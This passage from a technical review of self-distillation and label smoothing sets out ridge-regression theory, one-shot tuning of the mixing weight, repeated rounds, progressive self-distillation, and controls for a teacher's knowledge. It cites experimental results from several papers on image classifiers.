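where R″ measures how sharply the error curve bends at its minimum. In the one-dimensional calculation, the two sides are equal, so the condition never holds. Dang and colleagues checked it on four datasets. It held on BlogFeedback and Air Quality, where self-distillation did beat the best ridge penalty, and failed on Communities and Crime and on CIFAR-10, where it did not. A developer who can tune the penalty well may therefore gain nothing from self-distillation.

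The result is more useful when tuning is difficult. One calculation used a simplified setting with no preferred direction in the data or signal, and a first fit with almost no penalty. With one feature for every five examples and a signal-to-noise ratio of 2, self-distillation's error was less than 0.01% from the best possible.

They also propose a way to estimate ξ* from the training data alone. A model's errors on its training data are too small, because it has adapted to those labels. Generalized cross-validation corrects for this by dividing the errors by 1 − df/n, where n is the number of examples and df is the effective number of coefficients the model has used. With 100 examples and df = 20, each error grows by a quarter. The corrected errors of the two fits give estimates of R, C and R_pd, the error of the fit to predictions alone, and then

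ξ* ≈ (R − C)/(R + R_pd − 2C)

For example, estimates of R = 1.00, R_pd = 0.90 and C = 0.93 give ξ* = 1.75 and a predicted error of 0.88, which is lower than the error of either fit. This "one-shot" method needs no validation set or search over weights. Dang and colleagues prove that its estimate approaches the true best weight as the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion. Its predicted error was closest to the measured error where the training and test data were similar.

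One-shot tuning needs the original labels. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, consider a developer who has a trained model but no longer has its training data. The developer trains a student on the model's predictions for new, unlabelled inputs, then mixes the two models' predictions. With the best weight, the mixture beats the original model for almost every choice of penalties. The researchers prove that this weight cannot be determined from unlabelled data alone, but a small labelled sample is enough to estimate it. Li and Cai similarly proved that unlabelled data is not always enough to tell whether a student improves on its teacher.

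### Weights above 1 in classification

Das and Sanghavi tested their prediction on image classifiers. They trained only the last layer of a network pretrained on other images, and corrupted half of the training labels. In some datasets, the wrong labels were random. In CIFAR-100, they came from related classes, so one type of fish might be labeled as another. In Food-101, they came from the five classes that a model trained on correct labels confused most with the true one. The table shows the refit's gain in test accuracy over the first fit, in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

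| Data and corruption | Network | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 1 | ξ = 1.5 | ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256, random | ResNet-34 | 5.18 | 8.54 | 10.04 | 8.56 |
| Caltech-256, random | VGG-16 | 0.89 | 2.01 | 3.13 | 4.22 |
| CIFAR-100, related classes | ResNet-34 | 2.46 | 4.19 | 4.46 | 3.52 |
| CIFAR-100, related classes | VGG-16 | 2.69 | 5.29 | 7.20 | 6.42 |
| Food-101, easily confused classes | ResNet-34 | 0.97 | 1.85 | 1.86 | 1.53 |
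| Food-101, easily confused classes | VGG-16 | 2.14 | 3.85 | 4.39 | 3.53 |

The best weight was above 1 in all six cases, although its advantage over ξ = 1 was negligible for Food-101 with ResNet-34. For Caltech-256 with VGG-16, the gain kept rising with ξ, reaching 5.86 points at ξ = 3.5.

A weight above 1 can make a target probability negative. At ξ = 1.5, this happens whenever the first fit gave the labelled class a probability below one third. Cross-entropy then has no minimum for that example, because driving the class's probability towards zero lowers the loss without limit. Weight decay, the neural-network version of the ridge penalty, kept the loss bounded in these experiments. A large network with all its layers trained might be less stable with such targets.

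The gains increased with label noise. With ξ = 1, the refit on Caltech-256 with ResNet-34 gained 8.54 points when 50% of the labels were randomly wrong, 6.14 at 30% and 2.51 at 10%. With clean labels, it lost 0.04 points on Caltech-256, 0.23 on CIFAR-100 and 0.37 on Food-101. Both fits used the same weight decay, the first value the researchers tried, so these figures do not show how much increasing the weight decay alone would have helped.

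Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, addressed that problem by choosing the best penalty for the first fit as well. They analysed a linear classifier that separates two overlapping clouds of points, some with flipped labels. The refit uses only the first fit's predictions as labels, so ξ is 1. They calculated the error with a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and confirmed the results by simulation.

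Without label noise, the best refit reduced the error by less than 0.4 percentage points. With noise, the reductions were larger, and hardened predictions did nearly as well as soft ones where the reductions were greatest. Most of the benefit therefore came from correcting flipped labels rather than from the extra information in soft labels. With two classes, though, a soft label can't show which wrong answers resemble the right one, so the analysis leaves out a large part of what soft labels might offer.

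The researchers also tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs with 40% of the labels flipped. With ResNet-18 features, self-distillation improved accuracy by about 5% when the training set was medium-sized and hardly at all when it was large. Hardened predictions again accounted for a substantial part of the gain.

### Repeated rounds

A developer can repeat self-distillation, training each round on a mixture of the original labels and the previous round's predictions. *Even Your Teacher Needs Guidance* (Borup and Andersen, 2021) analyses this for kernel ridge regression, which can fit curves as well as straight lines. In the paper, α is the share of the original labels, which corresponds to 1 − w.

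In one dimension with s = 0.8 and w = 1, the multiplier falls from 0.8 to 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41, and approaches zero with further rounds. Giving the original labels some weight prevents this collapse. With w = 0.75, for example, the multiplier settles at 0.5. Borup and Andersen prove that infinitely many rounds with a constant w below 1 are equivalent to a single ridge fit with the penalty λ/(1 − w), which is four times the original penalty in this example. This holds in any number of dimensions, so self-distillation can beat a single ridge fit with a well-tuned penalty only if it stops after a limited number of rounds or changes w between them.

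They also derived the best weight for each round from a validation set. In an example with 11 noisy points on a sine curve, one refit with the best weight was enough, and later rounds changed the curve very little. With w fixed at 1, the curve first improved and then flattened towards zero. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the estimated weights gave accuracy similar to that of the best constant weight. Estimating the weight takes two training runs per round, so five rounds require 11 runs including the first fit, compared with 51 to try ten constant weights for the same number of rounds.

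Takanami and colleagues found that extra rounds help most with medium-sized datasets. With a large dataset and balanced classes, about three rounds brought the error close to what clean labels would have given. With a small dataset, even ten rounds hardly helped, because the first fit was too poor to correct the labels. In a version with very strong penalties and too few examples for the amount of overlap between the clouds, repeating the rounds endlessly left the classifier guessing at random. The classifier extracted most of the signal in the first few rounds, while the noise in its predictions kept growing.

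### Progressive self-distillation

Self-distillation normally requires training a model at least twice. Kim, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets*, do it in a single run by using the model's predictions from the previous epoch. In epoch t of T, the weight on those predictions is

w = w_max · t/T

The weight grows because early predictions are unreliable. On CIFAR-100, w_max was 0.8 and training lasted 300 epochs, so w was 0.4 halfway through. By the end, the given label made up a fifth of the target.

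Let p be the current prediction, p′ the previous epoch's, and y the given label. The gradient with respect to the logits is

(p − y) − w(p′ − y)

If the prediction has not changed since the previous epoch, this is (1 − w)(p − y), the same as in version (a). The gradient is smaller for examples on which the model is improving quickly. Provided w is not too large, the method multiplies an example's gradient by about

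1 − w·(previous probability of a wrong answer)/(current probability of a wrong answer)

Suppose w is 0.4. The factor is 0.2 if the probability of a wrong answer has fallen from 0.4 to 0.2, but 0.59 if it has fallen only from 0.80 to 0.78. The method therefore gives hard examples relatively more weight. Kim and colleagues regard this as an advantage, and on clean data it may be. With noisy labels, many of the hardest examples are mislabelled, so the method could emphasise the labels that Arazo and colleagues' loss-based weight would reject.

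Kim and colleagues compared the method with label smoothing on CIFAR-100. The table shows averages over three runs. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Network | Error (%): hard labels | Error (%): label smoothing | Error (%): progressive | Calibration error: hard labels | Calibration error: label smoothing | Calibration error: progressive |
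|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 24.18 | 20.94 | 20.82 | 11.84 | 10.79 | 1.77 |
| ResNet-101 | 20.75 | 19.84 | 19.43 | 10.02 | 3.43 | 6.92 |
| DenseNet-121 | 20.05 | 19.80 | 18.73 | 7.34 | 3.76 | 3.71 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 18.65 | 17.60 | 17.28 | 4.17 | 22.14 | 9.15 |
| PyramidNet | 16.80 | 17.82 | 15.49 | 8.04 | 3.46 | 1.83 |

Progressive self-distillation had the lowest error on all five networks, though on ResNet-18 it beat label smoothing by only 0.12 points. It gave better calibration than hard labels on four networks and worse calibration on ResNeXt-29. On ImageNet, a ResNet-152 had an error of 22.19% with hard labels, 21.73% with label smoothing and 21.41% with progressive self-distillation. The method also scored highest on three translation tests, beating label smoothing by 0.6 to 0.7 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, on two of them and by 3.0 points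 on the third.

### Label smoothing as a teacher without knowledge

Label smoothing is a demanding comparison because a uniform distribution contains no knowledge about the example. Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, point out that label smoothing is equivalent to distillation from a teacher that guesses at random. Distillation often divides the teacher's logits by a temperature above 1 to flatten its probabilities, and at a high temperature any teacher's soft labels approach the uniform distribution used in label smoothing.

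Yuan and colleagues asked whether a teacher has to be good. In their experiments, the student trained on a mixture of true labels and the teacher's soft labels. They first reversed the usual roles by having a smaller network teach a larger one. On CIFAR-100, the smaller network, MobileNetV2, was 68.38% accurate, and ResNet18 was 75.87% accurate. With MobileNetV2 as its teacher, ResNet18 improved by 1.41 points.

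They then used teachers whose training they had stopped early. The table compares MobileNetV2's gain from each with its gain from a fully trained teacher of the same type.

| Teacher | Accuracy when stopped early (%) | Student's gain, teacher stopped early | Student's gain, teacher fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 15.48 | 2.27 | 2.67 |
| ResNet50 | 45.82 | 3.09 | 2.66 |
| ResNeXt29 | 51.94 | 3.14 | 3.27 |

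A teacher with 15% accuracy provided 85% of the gain that a fully trained teacher did. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, poorly trained teachers provided a smaller share of the gain. A ResNet18 teacher with 9.41% accuracy improved MobileNetV2 by 1.16 points, compared with 1.64 for the fully trained version, and ShuffleNetV2 by 0.15 points, compared with 0.68.

The poor teachers in these experiments may still have given their students useful information. Random guessing on CIFAR-100 would be right 1% of the time, so a teacher with 15% accuracy has learned something, perhaps that a trout looks more like a shark than like a bus. The students also had the true labels, which limited the harm from the teacher's errors. The researchers searched for settings for each experiment, and a high temperature or a small weight on the teacher's predictions would have limited that harm further.

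The researchers' hand-made teacher is stronger evidence. It always gives the correct class the highest probability and contains no information about which classes are alike. It improved a large network, ResNeXt101, by 0.48 points on ImageNet, and they report that it did about as well as ordinary distillation. They conclude that the regularizing effect of soft labels matters at least as much as the knowledge in them.

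They also tested ordinary self-distillation, in which a trained copy of the student is the teacher. It raised the accuracy of ResNeXt29 on CIFAR-100 from 81.03% to 82.08%. Kim and colleagues found that this method beat training on hard labels on all five of their CIFAR-100 networks, but beat label smoothing on only two. On ImageNet, its error was higher than that of hard labels alone (22.76% against 22.19%).

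### Smoothing that differs by example

Zhang and Sabuncu interpret self-distillation as label smoothing that differs by example, and they tested whether this variation matters. They first trained ten generations of a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, each learning only from the previous one's predictions. Accuracy generally rose, and so did the average entropy of the predictions and what they call confidence diversity, which is how widely the probability of the labelled class varied between examples.

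They then trained a single refit at different temperatures. Raising the temperature improved accuracy more than ten generations had. Above a temperature of about 2.5, entropy continued to rise, but confidence diversity and accuracy levelled off. This suggests that the variation between examples matters more than the average softness, although it is only a correlation.

The main experiment matched the average softness of the two methods' targets. With label smoothing, the labelled class always had a target of 0.85. With self-distillation, the given label had a weight of 0.6, and the researchers adjusted the temperature until the labelled class's average target was also about 0.85. A typical picture might then have a target of 0.95 and an ambiguous one 0.75. They ran each method five times with ResNet and DenseNet on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs.

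Self-distillation was more accurate than label smoothing in every experiment, and its calibration was generally much better. The amount of smoothing alone cannot explain these differences, because both methods applied the same amount on average. But the researchers did not tune either method, so the result does not show that self-distillation would beat label smoothing at its best setting.

Soft predictions also differ from smoothed labels in how they divide probability among the wrong classes. To separate this difference from the variation between examples, Zhang and Sabuncu invented Beta smoothing. It ranks the examples in each batch by the model's confidence, using a running average of recent versions of the model. It draws random amounts of smoothing and assigns the smallest to the most confident example. The wrong classes share the remaining probability equally, so the labels contain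 no information about which classes are alike.

Beta smoothing beat ordinary label smoothing in every experiment except ResNet on CIFAR-100, and on CUB-200 it came close to self-distillation. Varying the smoothing by example therefore helps by itself. The rest of self-distillation's advantage may come from information about which classes are similar, or from identifying ambiguous examples more accurately. The learnability method from Anthropic's automated study also varies the smoothing by example.

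### Opposite effects on confidence

Smoothing and hardened predictions both change a label, but smoothing lowers confidence while hardened predictions raise it. The table shows the target for A when the given label is a hard A, there are two possible answers, and w is 0.2.

| Mixed with the label | Student gives A 0.9 | Student gives A 0.6 | Student gives A 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform distribution (label smoothing) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
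| Soft prediction | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Hardened prediction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Label smoothing makes a student less confident if it gives A more than 0.9, whereas the hardened prediction moves any student that favours A towards certainty. If the given label is instead a teacher's soft label of 0.7 for A, and the student also favours A, smoothing lowers the target to 0.66 and hardening raises it to 0.76. Pereyra and colleagues' penalty on confident outputs discourages confidence, as smoothing does, while OpenAI's confidence loss encourages it, as hardening does.

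These methods suit different problems. Smoothing helps when the labels are mostly right and the model is overconfident. It also weakens a wrong label, but it doesn't favour the right class over the other classes. With ten classes and w = 0.1, a mislabelled image of a dog has a target of 0.01 for "dog" whether or not the student recognises the animal. A hardened prediction would put all 0.1 on "dog" if the student recognised it, and on a wrong class if not.

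Smoothing can still help with noisy labels. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) cites work in which a teacher trained with smoothed labels worked better for distillation from noisy data. It also cites an earlier finding that smoothing a teacher's labels improves its calibration but makes it less useful for distillation. A likely reason is that smoothing trains the teacher to treat all wrong classes alike, so its soft labels carry less information about which of them resemble the right one. When many labels are wrong, the benefit of reducing overconfidence in them may outweigh this loss of information.

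### Controls for the teacher's knowledge

Mixing hard labels with a uniform distribution can improve on training with hard labels alone, so a gain from a teacher's soft labels does not show that the student learned anything from the teacher. Attributing the gain to the teacher's knowledge requires a control that softens the labels equally without using that knowledge. The minimum is label smoothing with the same average target for the labelled class. Zhang and Sabuncu's comparison meets this standard, but Kim and colleagues' does not, because their weight on past predictions rose to 0.8 while their label smoothing on ImageNet used a weight of 0.1.

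Matching the teacher's average confidence does not reproduce how its confidence varies between examples. A stricter control would keep the teacher's probability for the labelled class on every example and divide the rest equally among the other classes. If a teacher gives "dog" 0.7 and "wolf" 0.25 among 100 classes, the control gives "dog" 0.7 and each of the other 99 classes about 0.003. Any advantage of the teacher's soft labels over this control comes from their information about which wrong answers are plausible. To test whether the soft labels also carry information about which individual pictures are ambiguous, researchers could shuffle them among pictures with the same given label. Shuffling preserves the average, the spread and the typical similarities between classes, but pairs each soft label with a different picture.

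The student trained without a teacher also needs its own well-tuned weight decay, because the ridge results show that self-distillation can partly act as a change in the penalty. With noisy labels, another check is to measure the student's accuracy on the mislabelled training examples against their true labels. Label smoothing can only weaken the wrong labels, so a student that gets more of these examples right than the smoothed control has probably benefited from correct predictions in its targets. For language models, the corresponding control is Ding and Zhang's fixed penalty on unlikely tokens.
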